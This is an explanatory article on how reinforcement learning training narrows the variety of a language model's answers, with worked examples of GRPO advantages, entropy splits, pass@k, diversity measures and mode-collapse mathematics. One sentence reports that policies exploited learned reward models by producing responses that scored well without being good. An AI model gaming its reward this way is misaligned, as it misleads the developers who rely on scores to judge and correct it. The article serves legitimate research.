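# How reinforcement learning narrows what a language model tries, and what the narrowing shows about the model

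## How a language model is trained against a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rating its behaviour with a scoring rule, then updating the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Companies have used it at scale since 2022 to train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. At first they used it to make answers more helpful, and from late 2024 they relied on it to improve mathematics, programming and other work that a computer can check. Scores usually rise, and the model's answers also tend to become more alike. Over a hundred attempts at one problem, the trained model may use a single approach where the earlier model used several. Narrowing means any such concentration on fewer distinct outputs, whether helpful or harmful. Researchers disagree about how much variety is lost and what the loss shows about the abilities the model had before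 this training.

### A model as a distribution over responses

A language model works on tokens, chunks of text about the size of a word or part of one. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. To write a response, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities the model gave its tokens. For example, a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2 has probability 0.09. The model's next-token probabilities therefore define a distribution over complete responses to any prompt. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the policy, and a complete response drawn from it during training is called a rollout.

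In their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that this setting is unusual because the environment only appends the chosen token to the text. Unlike a robot's surroundings, it can't react unpredictably, so all the randomness comes from the policy itself.

### The stages before reinforcement learning

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. It adjusts the model's billions of parameters to raise the probability the model gives to each next token in the training documents. Supervised fine-tuning then applies the same objective to a smaller set of prompts paired with good responses, which teaches the model to answer prompts instead of merely continuing them. Preference tuning uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one labeled. In reinforcement learning proper, the model trains on its own responses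 and their scores.

Training recipes vary. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million instruction examples and about a million preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning on only about 10,000 prompts. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without fine-tuning it first. In 2026, several developers train a set of specialist models by reinforcement learning and then merge their skills into one model.

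Because the starting points for reinforcement learning vary, the term "base model" is ambiguous. The safest reading is the model just before the reinforcement learning under discussion, whether or not it was purely pretrained. For example, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, start from pretrained models for mathematics but from fine-tuned ones for programming.

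### Where the reward comes from

The reward is a number assigned to each rollout. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a separate reward model to predict which one they would prefer. The reward model then scores each rollout. This method suits a prompt such as "explain opportunity cost", where clarity and completeness matter and no single answer is correct.

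Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In Lambert's example, the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, and the program extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with 77. For code, the program runs a set of tests. In the arithmetic case it checks only the final answer, so two different correct derivations earn the same reward, as does a response that reaches 77 through two errors that cancel out.

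DeepSeek chose rule-based rewards for R1-Zero because it had seen policies exploit learned reward models in long runs by finding responses that scored well without being good. For the later R1 model, it added preference rewards for general prompts, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

RLHF and RLVR differ in where the score comes from, not in the update rule. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) makes this point by putting both in one mathematical framework. Much of the theory therefore applies to both. The difference that matters for narrowing is that a reward model can give two correct answers different scores, and so favour one style over another, whereas a checker that gives 1 or 0 cannot.

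### One step of GRPO

Many experiments on narrowing use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. GRPO drops this second model and instead compares the rewards of several rollouts for the same prompt.

Suppose the policy produces eight rollouts for a mathematics problem, and the checker marks two right and six wrong. The mean reward is 0.25. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each rollout then gets an advantage, which expresses how much better it did than the group:

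advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and an incorrect one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The two positive advantages exactly cancel the six negative ones.

For each rollout, GRPO uses calculus to find the direction to change the parameters that makes the rollout more probable. It moves the parameters in that direction in proportion to the rollout's advantage, or in the opposite direction if the advantage is negative. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so if a correct response contains a pointless detour, the update makes the detour more likely too.

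The advantages depend heavily on how the group splits:

| Right out of 8 | Mean | Spread | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

When all eight rollouts are wrong, or all eight are right, each reward equals the mean, so the reward produces no update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove a general version of this. With rewards of 1 or 0, the update for a prompt equals the spread of the group's rewards multiplied by the average direction that favours the right rollouts minus the average direction that favours the wrong ones. The spread is largest when half the rollouts are right, and zero when all the rewards are the same.

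If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of G rollouts is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. When the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, about 66% of groups of eight are unanimous. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, and calculated that 44% of groups would be unanimous across the whole set. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, discards unanimous groups and samples replacements. Dr. GRPO, another variant, still subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the spread, which gives very hard and very easy problems less weight relative to those of medium difficulty.

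A real run repeats this step thousands of times. R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. Its average accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### Two limits on how far the policy moves

Clipping limits how far training on one batch of rollouts pushes the policy. In the R1-Zero run, the policy generated 8,192 responses at a time, and the training split them into 16 portions with an update after each. By the last update, the policy had already changed fifteen times since generating the responses. GRPO, like PPO, therefore tracks the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when it was sampled. It stops pushing a token up once the ratio passes 1 + ε, and stops pushing one down once the ratio falls below 1 − ε. With ε at 0.2,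 a token that started at 0.50 gets no further upward push once its probability passes 0.60.

Since the limit is a ratio, a token that started at a probability of 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. Lambert warns that clipping can therefore keep a model from learning rare but important steps. The value of ε varies widely in practice. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the first reinforcement learning stage of R1 used an ε of 10, and that lower values hurt performance while higher ones risked instability.

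The KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts over the whole run. Training maximises reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probability distribution lies from that of a fixed reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before the run. A large β keeps the policy close to its starting point. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. The R1-Zero run used 0.001 and also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty measured drift from a recent policy rather than the original one. The penalty made most sense for RLHF, where a policy that drifts far enough will find the flaws in its reward model. Lambert notes that many training programs now switch it off when rewards are verifiable. A strong penalty directly resists narrowing, so this setting matters when comparing studies of narrowing.

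### Exploration as sampling

A language model explores mostly by sampling rollouts from its policy, whereas a robot trained with reinforcement learning can explore by entering an unfamiliar room. A response that is never sampled earns no reward, however good it would have been.

A small artificial case makes this concrete. Take one problem with three correct solution methods. A solution method is a distinct way of solving the problem, as opposed to a different wording of the same way; real methods each cover a great many wordings, but here each counts as one response. The base model's probabilities are:

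- Method A: 0.30
- Method B: 0.05
- Method C: 0.01
- Sixteen different wrong answers: 0.04 each, 0.64 together

The chance of a correct answer is 0.36. A group of eight rollouts will miss A about 6% of the time, B 66% of the time, and C 92% of the time. C is still absent from 85% of groups of 16, and from 53% of groups of 64, the size *DeepSeekMath* used. If a group contains exactly two correct rollouts, there is about a 70% chance that both are A. In that case, each A gets an advantage of +1.73, and the update doesn't directly raise or lower the probability of B or C.

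The checker rewards all three methods equally. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that several common training algorithms maximise some function of the total probability on correct answers. In the example that total is 0.36, and it would still be 0.36 if A held all of it. Sampling and the update rule, rather than the reward, therefore determine how the total is divided among the three methods.

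*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tested what happens when the policy never samples a correct answer. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters had to find the route from the centre of a star-shaped network, which had ten branches of ten points each, to the tip of one branch. The model never succeeded before training, and training it with Dr. GRPO did not help. Three more elaborate methods, which reward partial progress, credit individual steps or encourage varied responses, also failed. Two of them judge a partial solution by having a model finish it many times and counting the successes, so they provided no useful signal as long as every attempt failed.

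When training included an equal share of easier networks, with five branches of five points each, the model learned to solve the original task without any change to the algorithm. Other easier networks taught it habits that didn't help on that task. With only two branches, it learned to try two and stop, and with branches of two points, it learned to look the answer up in the list of connections. This result comes from one small model on one puzzle, but it adds to the rule about sampling. An answer the model is too unlikely to sample now can become likely enough if training on related problems shifts the policy towards it.

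According to the theoretical analysis in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026), training needs a manageable number of scored attempts when the base model gives correct responses a non-trivial probability. When only the final outcome is rewarded, any method may, in the worst case, need exponentially many attempts to improve much on the base model.

This dependence on sampling raises the questions of what narrows and what the narrowing shows about the model. Suppose training lifts A from 0.30 to 0.90. If all of that gain came from wrong answers, the model has only become more reliable. If B and C have also nearly disappeared, it has lost alternatives that might have been the only way to solve some other problem, and Yue and colleagues argue that current RLVR does cause this loss. On the second question, method A already appeared in nearly one response in three before any reward was given,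 so its rise is better evidence of what the model learned in pretraining than of anything reinforcement learning taught it. A method that the base model practically never produced would be harder to explain. It might have been present all along at a probability too low to notice, or training might have assembled it from parts that the model already had.

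## Measures of exploration and diversity

Researchers have to measure how varied the policy's outputs are to find out whether method A gained its probability from wrong answers or from methods B and C. Some measures describe how the policy spreads probability over tokens or whole responses. Others compare the text of sampled responses, or count the solution methods among the correct ones. These measures can move in opposite directions during one training run, so a report that diversity fell is hard to interpret unless it specifies the measure.

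### Token entropy and sequence entropy

Entropy expresses how spread out a probability distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0, a fair coin has 0.69 nats, and a choice among 16 equally likely options has 2.77 nats. The exponential of the entropy, exp(H), converts these values to numbers of options, which are 1, 2 and 16. When the options are not equally likely, exp(H) gives an effective number of options. For example, two options with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33 nats and count as about 1.4 options.

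Token entropy applies this formula to the next-token distribution at every position in the rollouts and averages the results. If the model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy at that position is 1.03 nats. The calculation takes little compute because the model already produces these probabilities. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, computes token entropy in one line of code and calls it "the single most useful diagnostic in RL". It treats low entropy as a sign that the policy has stopped exploring, and recommends keeping entropy in a middle range, where a few tokens hold most but not all of the probability.

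That interpretation has two weaknesses. Correctness is a property of the whole response, and *The Illusion of Diversity* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a policy can keep its token entropy high by varying plausible words on the way to wrong answers. Token entropy also doesn't show whether two differently worded rollouts use the same idea, and *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) finds this limitation in token-level methods generally.

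Sequence entropy applies the formula to complete responses. There are too many possible responses to sum over, so researchers estimate it by sampling responses and averaging −ln(probability). A response with probability 0.09, like the three-token one in the previous section, contributes 2.41 nats. Sequence entropy equals the expected sum of the token entropies along a response, so it grows with length. Responses of 1,000 tokens that average 0.3 nats per token have a sequence entropy of about 300 nats, and responses of 2,000 tokens with the same average have about 600. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) warns that papers often call both token entropy and sequence entropy "policy entropy".

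Most problems have far more possible wrong responses than right ones, so a high sequence entropy may mostly reflect varied errors. Fu and colleagues therefore propose "effective entropy", which leaves the wrong responses out of the sum. In the running example it is 0.56 nats, but it would still be 0.37 nats if A held the whole 0.36, leaving only one method. As Fu and colleagues acknowledge, effective entropy combines the success rate with the variety of correct responses, so measuring variety alone takes a separate test.

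### Pass@k

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. The standard way to estimate it comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex. For each problem, the evaluator samples n responses, where n is at least k, counts the c correct ones, and calculates

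pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of possible groups of k that contain no correct response. If 2 of 16 responses are correct and k is 4, there are 1,820 groups of four, and 1,001 of them contain only wrong responses, so the estimate is 1 − 1,001/1,820 = 0.45. The evaluator then averages the estimates over problems.

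Chen and colleagues' formula gives an unbiased estimate of pass@k, provided that the draws are independent. Using the observed success rate, 2/16, to calculate 1 − (1 − 0.125)⁴ = 0.41 is simpler, but they show that this method gives estimates that are too low on average. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) adds that n should be reasonably large relative to k, or the formula's estimate will be unstable. Chen and colleagues sampled 200 responses per problem for values of k up to 100. With few samples, estimates are worst for the hardest problems. A policy that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing all 16 attempts, and the estimate is then zero for every k.

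The result also depends on temperature, a sampling setting that sharpens the next-token distribution at values below 1 and flattens it at values above 1. At a temperature of 0.6, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become about 0.61, 0.26 and 0.13. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 worked best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, where more varied samples help. A comparison at a single temperature can therefore favour whichever model that temperature suits.

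On any one problem, pass@k depends only on the total probability of a correct response. In the running example, pass@8 is 97%, and it would still be 97% if all the probability of B and C moved to A. *SPS* (2026) therefore describes pass@k as "only an indirect proxy for exploration". Averaged over many problems at large k, pass@k estimates coverage, the range of problems the policy can solve. Researchers have long disputed whether reinforcement learning shrinks coverage, but a policy could keep its coverage and still lose most of its alternative methods.

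### Comparing the text of responses

The simplest text measure counts distinct n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) divides the number of distinct 4-grams in all responses to a problem by the total number of 4-grams. This measure can count rewording as diversity. With pairs of words instead of 4-grams, "The sum is 77" and "the total is 77" score 0.83 because five of their six pairs are distinct, though both sentences make the same claim.

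Longer texts also repeat themselves more, which lowers the ratio. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) corrects for this by dividing the number of distinct n-grams by the number expected from random draws. The score is U / (V × [1 − (1 − 1/V)^T]), averaged over n from 1 to 5, where U is the number of distinct n-grams, T is the total number of n-grams, and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

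Embedding distance is meant to measure differences in meaning rather than wording. A separate model converts each response into a vector, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Karouzos and colleagues average the cosine similarity over all pairs of responses and subtract it from 1. A score of 0 means the embeddings are identical, and a score near 1 means the responses are unrelated. What counts as similar depends on the embedding model. Two proofs of one theorem share most of their vocabulary, so a general-purpose model may place them close together even when the arguments differ. Karouzos and colleagues delete the reasoning that precedes each final answer, so their scores do not measure the diversity of the reasoning.

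Variety in wording and variety in meaning can move in opposite directions. On creative-writing prompts, one released model had a higher n-gram score than its pretrained version (0.80 against 0.23) but a lower embedding distance (0.20 against 0.54), so its stories were more similar even though their wording was more varied. *Back to Basics* (2026) reports a milder case of the reverse. Its training method slightly lowered the share of distinct 2-grams among correct solutions to competition problems, but the paper reports more variety in structure and meaning.

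The Vendi score converts pairwise similarities into an effective number of different responses. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, divide a table of the similarities between all K responses by K and calculate its eigenvalues, which are positive or zero and sum to 1. The score is exp(H), where H is the entropy of the eigenvalues treated as probabilities. Sixteen responses score 1 if they are identical and 16 if they are completely dissimilar. Two responses with a similarity of 0.8 have eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, so they count as about 1.4 responses.

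The user of the Vendi score chooses its similarity function, which determines the kind of diversity the score measures. Karouzos and colleagues note that if the function is the cosine between embeddings, agreement between the Vendi score and embedding distance is not independent confirmation. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family that weights common and rare items differently. Low-order versions are more sensitive to rare items, so they suit a search for methods like C. The infinite-order version is the most sensitive to duplicates.

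Contradiction scoring uses a classifier trained to estimate whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Karouzos and colleagues pair the sentences of two responses by position and subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of implication. They average the result over all pairs in both directions, then subtract that average from 1. Responses that imply each other score 0, unrelated ones score 1, and contradictory ones score more than 1. The answers "77" and "75" contradict each other, so errors raise the score, while two correct derivations of 77 may score low even if they differ. On contested political and moral questions, Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether a model's contradictions reflected several viewpoints or incoherence.

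Karouzos and colleagues measure how much two programs differ by comparing their syntax trees, which a parser builds from the code to represent how its operations nest. They collect all the subtrees up to a height of four and calculate 1 − (subtrees in common / subtrees in either program). They include only programs that pass their tests. Spacing and comments don't affect this distance, but rewriting a loop as a recursive function does, even if the underlying idea is the same.

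Some studies also count distinct final answers. In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters gave an average of 8.94 different final answers to each AIME 2024 problem before the training under study. Each problem has one correct answer, so on average at least 7.94 of these answers were wrong.

### Counting solution methods

To count the methods a model uses, researchers need a rule for when two responses use the same one. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* groups responses using a model fine-tuned to judge whether two mathematical solutions take the same approach. The Qwen3 model produced about one group for every ten responses. Yu and colleagues also grouped correct solutions by core strategy and checked the grouping against human judgments.

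d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, avoid a judging model altogether. Their benchmark, ModeBench, consists of tasks for which a program can both check a solution and identify it. In its arithmetic and algebra tasks, two solutions differ when they reach the same answer by different steps. In its graph-colouring task, they differ when the colourings differ, which is closer to a variety of answers than of methods.

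Once the responses have labels, one can count the distinct correct methods in k samples, but this count rises with accuracy because a policy that is right more often has more chances to produce each method. d'Aliberti and colleagues therefore use the probability that two correct responses differ in method, 1 − Σq², where q is each method's share of the correct responses. Yu and colleagues use the effective number of methods, exp(H), where H is the entropy of those shares.

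In the running example, A, B and C hold 83%, 14% and 3% of the correct probability. Suppose training removes every wrong answer and leaves A at 0.90, B at 0.08 and C at 0.02:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@8 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Distinct correct methods expected in 8 samples | 1.36 | 1.64 |
| Chance that two correct responses differ in method | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Effective number of methods | 1.69 | 1.46 |

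The raw count rises even though the correct responses have become more concentrated. Yu and colleagues summarise such a change as mode retention, the effective number divided by its starting value. Mode retention here is 86%.

The number of distinct methods also depends on sample size. With the shares unchanged at 83%, 14% and 3%, six correct responses contain 1.75 distinct methods on average, and sixteen contain 2.27. A more accurate policy produces more correct responses per prompt, so it appears more varied. For this reason, Fu and colleagues compare models on equal numbers of correct responses. Estimates of the effective number tend to be too low in small samples, which often miss rare methods. The pairwise measure varies less with sample size. When d'Aliberti and colleagues went from 8 to 32 samples per problem, it changed by at most 0.010 in the models they trained without their diversity-preserving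 method.

### Splitting entropy by outcome

Yu and colleagues show exactly how errors and correct responses contribute to sequence entropy. Let Y be the response to a given prompt and R the checker's result, right or wrong. The entropy of Y and R together can be broken down in two ways:

H(Y, R) = H(Y) + H(R given Y)

H(Y, R) = H(R) + H(Y given R)

The checker always gives the same result for the same response, so once Y is known there is no uncertainty left about R, and H(R given Y) is zero. The two right-hand sides are equal, so H(Y) = H(R) + H(Y given R). Writing p for the probability of success and splitting H(Y given R) into its two cases gives

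H(Y) = H(R) + p × H(Y given success) + (1 − p) × H(Y given failure)

Total entropy is therefore the uncertainty about success, plus the entropy among successes and the entropy among failures, each weighted by the probability of that outcome. In the running example, this comes to 0.65 + 0.36 × 0.53 + 0.64 × 2.77 = 2.62 nats. About two thirds of the total comes from the variety of wrong answers.

Two hypothetical training runs show how badly the total can mislead. One removes every wrong answer and keeps A, B and C in the same proportions. The other doesn't change the probability of the wrong answers but moves all the probability of B and C to A.

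| | Start | Errors removed | B and C lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about success | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Contribution of successes | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Contribution of failures | 1.77 | 0 | 1.77 |
| Total entropy (nats) | 2.62 | 0.53 | 2.43 |
| Effective number of methods | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.00 |

Total entropy falls by 80% in the run that keeps all three methods, but by only 7% in the run that loses two of them. Someone tracking only total entropy would therefore misjudge which run had lost methods.

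In real responses, each method can also be worded in many ways. Yu and colleagues split the entropy among successes again, into the entropy of the choice of method and the average entropy of responses that share a method. With ten equally common methods, the choice contributes 2.3 nats, while the wording of a long response can contribute hundreds. A more standardised writing style can therefore lower sequence entropy far more than losing every alternative method would. Their full formula also separates correct answers with sound reasoning from those with faulty reasoning, since the checker accepts both.

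Token entropy splits more simply, into the average for successful responses, weighted by the success rate p, plus the average for failed responses, weighted by 1 − p. In the runs that Yu and colleagues measured, failed responses generally had higher token entropy. If the averages are 0.5 nats for failures and 0.3 for successes, raising the success rate from 36% to 90% lowers overall token entropy from 0.43 to 0.32, even if neither average changes. Logging the two averages separately shows whether the responses of either kind have changed in entropy.

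### Removed errors and lost alternatives

Karouzos and colleagues apply the same reasoning to embedding distance. They measure it over all 16 responses to a prompt, and again over only the correct ones if there are at least two. If the distance drops by 0.20 over all responses and by 0.10 over the correct ones, they attribute half of the loss to genuine narrowing and half to the removal of errors.

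One study compared trained models in the Olmo 3 family with the pretrained model they came from. Their training included supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, so the results do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The loss of useful alternatives, as opposed to mistakes, made up 83% of the drop in diversity on a test of following precise instructions and 57–64% on mathematics. It made up 38% on MBPP and less than 10% on HumanEval, which are both programming benchmarks. The two common views of diversity loss, that it destroys useful alternatives and that it only removes mistakes, are therefore each right for some tasks.

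These percentages depend on how varied the errors were at the start. In the running example, two random responses differ 88% of the time, and two correct ones differ 29% of the time. If training removed all the errors and also B and C, both figures would fall to zero. Only 32% of the loss would count as genuine narrowing, even though no alternative method would remain. The diversity among correct responses should therefore be reported separately.

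The choice of embedding may also partly explain the HumanEval result. By syntax-tree distance, one fully trained model's correct HumanEval programs scored 0.53. The pretrained model and versions trained only by reinforcement learning scored 0.89, but on a different benchmark, MBPP, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Template collapse in agents

All the measures so far compare responses to the same prompt, so they cannot reveal a failure that *RAGEN-2* calls template collapse. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained agents, which are language models that take actions over several turns and receive the result of each. An agent's written reasoning could vary from one attempt to the next but have little to do with the situation it faced.

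The relevant identity concerns the input X and the reasoning Z:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z given X)

The conditional entropy H(Z | X) measures how much the reasoning Z varies for a single input X. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much the reasoning reveals about the input. For example, suppose two agents are each given ten equally likely puzzles. The first picks at random from the same ten stock paragraphs for every puzzle, so it has 2.3 nats of conditional entropy and no mutual information. The second has a different fixed paragraph for each puzzle, so it has no conditional entropy and 2.3 nats of mutual information. The first agent would score higher on entropy measured on single prompts, even though its reasoning doesn't depend on the puzzle.

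Mutual information is impractical to calculate exactly for long texts, so Wang and colleagues estimate it from the training batch. For each piece of reasoning, they calculate the probability the model assigns it after every prompt in the batch, including the one that produced it. Retrieval accuracy is the share of cases in which the true prompt gives the highest probability. With 64 prompts, pure boilerplate would score about 1.6%, the level of chance. A continuous version takes the log probability of the reasoning under the true prompt and subtracts the log of its average probability across all the prompts. Neither measure requires a second model or extra rollouts.

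The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B on tasks including Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), grid navigation and mathematics. Each step used 8 prompts with 16 rollouts per prompt. Without intervention, mutual information fell well before the success rate did, while the entropy per input stayed high. Across runs with different settings, the best mutual-information score correlated with task success at +0.39, and the entropy measures correlated with it at between −0.11 and −0.14.

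Wang and colleagues trace the collapse to prompts whose rollouts all earn similar rewards. Such prompts give little or no reward-driven update, as with the unanimous groups in GRPO, but the KL penalty and the entropy bonus still apply at full strength and push in the same way whatever the prompt. To test this, the researchers ranked prompts by reward variance and trained a separate Sokoban agent on each quarter of the ranking. The agent trained on the highest-variance quarter succeeded 21.1% of the time and had a mutual-information score of 0.95. For the lowest quarter, the figures were 11.0% and 0.73. The two agents' reasoning entropies were close, at 2.02 and 1.87.

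Training only on the prompts with the most reward variance at each step raised Sokoban success from 12.9% to 28.9% with PPO, but lowered grid navigation success by 3 percentage points with GRPO. The benefit also disappeared when the navigation task became so random that rewards varied mostly by chance.

A correlation of 0.39 is modest, and some of the paper's runs show the opposite pattern. One filtering setting raised Sokoban success from 17% to 45% while retrieval accuracy fell from 0.54 to 0.36. Low mutual information may also be appropriate when every prompt calls for the same plan. A falling score is a reason to read some rollouts, but it isn't proof that the agent has got worse.

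### What to log during a training run

Studies sample differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 responses per prompt from every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended temperature for the pretrained model was 1.0. Yu and colleagues sampled the same 200 prompts before training and at four later points. Their paired comparison of right and wrong responses used only questions with at least eight of each. The table combines practices like these into a plan for a single run. "Checkpoints" means the starting model and about four later versions, all tested on the same prompts.

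| What to log | How often | Samples | Temperature | False reading it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy, separately for right and wrong rollouts | Every step | All rollouts in the batch | As in training | Mistaking fewer errors for less exploration |
| Sequence entropy and response length | Every step | All rollouts in the batch | As in training | Mistaking longer responses for wider exploration |
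| Retrieval accuracy across prompts (agents) | Every step | All rollouts, from at least 8 prompts | As in training | Mistaking varied boilerplate for attention to the input |
| Pass@1 and pass@k | Checkpoints | About 2k per problem, such as 200 for k = 100 | Best value for each model and each k | Mistaking greater reliability for wider coverage |
| Effective number of methods, and chance that two correct responses differ | Checkpoints | At least 8 correct per problem, in equal numbers for each model | Same for all checkpoints | Mistaking new wordings or higher accuracy for new methods |
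| Embedding distance or Vendi score, for all responses and for correct ones | Checkpoints | 16 per prompt | Same for all checkpoints | Mistaking removed errors for lost alternatives |
| Distinct n-grams | Checkpoints | The same 16 | Same for all checkpoints | Mistaking more uniform wording for lost methods |
| Contradiction score (open questions) | Checkpoints | The same 16 | Same for all checkpoints | Mistaking paraphrases for different positions |
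| Syntax-tree distance (code) | Checkpoints | Correct programs among the 16 | Same for all checkpoints | Mistaking reformatted code for a new solution |

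## What the mathematics of the objective predicts

Researchers can calculate how training divides probability among methods A, B and C either by following the update rule step by step or by working out which policy would score best if training ran perfectly. The two calculations give different results for the running example, which is one reason they disagree about the cause of narrowing.

### Many policies earn the same reward

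A policy that always uses method A has an expected reward of 1. So does any mixture of methods A, B and C, such as 83% A, 14% B and 3% C. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calls this a degeneracy of binary rewards. Infinitely many policies tie for the highest expected reward, so expected reward alone doesn't single one out.

One of the tied policies, which Dymetman calls the filtered model, is a useful benchmark. It is the base model with its wrong answers removed and the probabilities of the remaining answers scaled up by the same factor so that they sum to 1. In the running example, it uses A, B and C 83%, 14% and 3% of the time. Dymetman proves that it has the smallest KL divergence from the base model of any policy that is always right. If training gives A a share above 83%, it has done more than remove wrong answers.

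### Why gradient ascent favours the likeliest answer

Suppose that the policy stores a separate score z for each complete response and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zₖ)

Let R be the success rate, the total probability of the correct responses. Raising the score of response i slightly raises its own probability at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and lowers the probability of every other response k at the rate pᵢpₖ. If i is correct, the effect on the success rate is

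pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) − pᵢ(R − pᵢ) = pᵢ(1 − R)

If i is wrong, the effect is −pᵢR. Gradient ascent changes each score in proportion to its effect on the success rate. The logarithm of the ratio pA/pB is zA − zB, so it grows at the rate

(pA − pB)(1 − R)

In the running example, this is (0.30 − 0.05) × 0.64 = 0.16 at the start. A and B earn the same reward, but the policy samples A six times as often, so A's score rises six times as fast. Solving the equations for the whole run gives these probabilities:

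| Success rate | A | B | C | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36% (start) | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.010 | 6 |
| 50% | 0.448 | 0.044 | 0.008 | 10 |
| 90% | 0.887 | 0.011 | 0.002 | 80 |
| 99% | 0.988 | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 760 |

B loses probability from the first step, even though every B response earns full reward. B's score rises, but A's rises faster, and the probabilities must sum to 1. This happens even with exact updates, so unlucky sampling isn't the cause.

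In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) derive the general law for rewards of any size. The log-ratio of two outcomes' probabilities grows at the rate pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ, where p is an outcome's probability and a is its reward minus the policy's average reward. They conclude that maximising expected reward inevitably leads to mode collapse, the literature's usual term for narrowing onto one or a few outputs.

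Their derivation supports the direction of the drift better than the speed they describe. With rewards of 1 or 0, the factor 1 − R shrinks as errors disappear, so one outcome's lead grows more slowly than the exponential rate they claim. By the last row of the table, the log-ratio is growing at about 0.01, a sixteenth of its starting rate. A's lead never stops growing, but a run that ends at 90% success stops well short of total collapse. Sinha and colleagues also say that the law holds whatever KL penalty or entropy bonus the developer adds, but this is true only of the part of the update that comes from the reward, since a penalty adds its own term.

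A grid with two destinations illustrates the mechanism. Both destinations earn equal reward, but 35 paths lead to one and only 7 to the other. GRPO with an entropy bonus found both early in training, yet by the end nearly all its attempts went to the one with 35 paths. A failure to discover the other destination therefore can't explain the result.

### Dividing the reward by the probability

Sinha and colleagues propose to cancel the factor pᵢ by dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, a method they call inverse probability scaling. The log-ratio of A to B then changes at the rate

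(rA − rB) − (pA − pB) × (sum of the rewards of all outcomes)

In the running example, the three methods each earn 1 and the wrong answers earn 0, so the starting rate is 0 − 0.25 × 3 = −0.75. A's lead shrinks until all three methods have a probability of one third. In general, the policy settles when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward.

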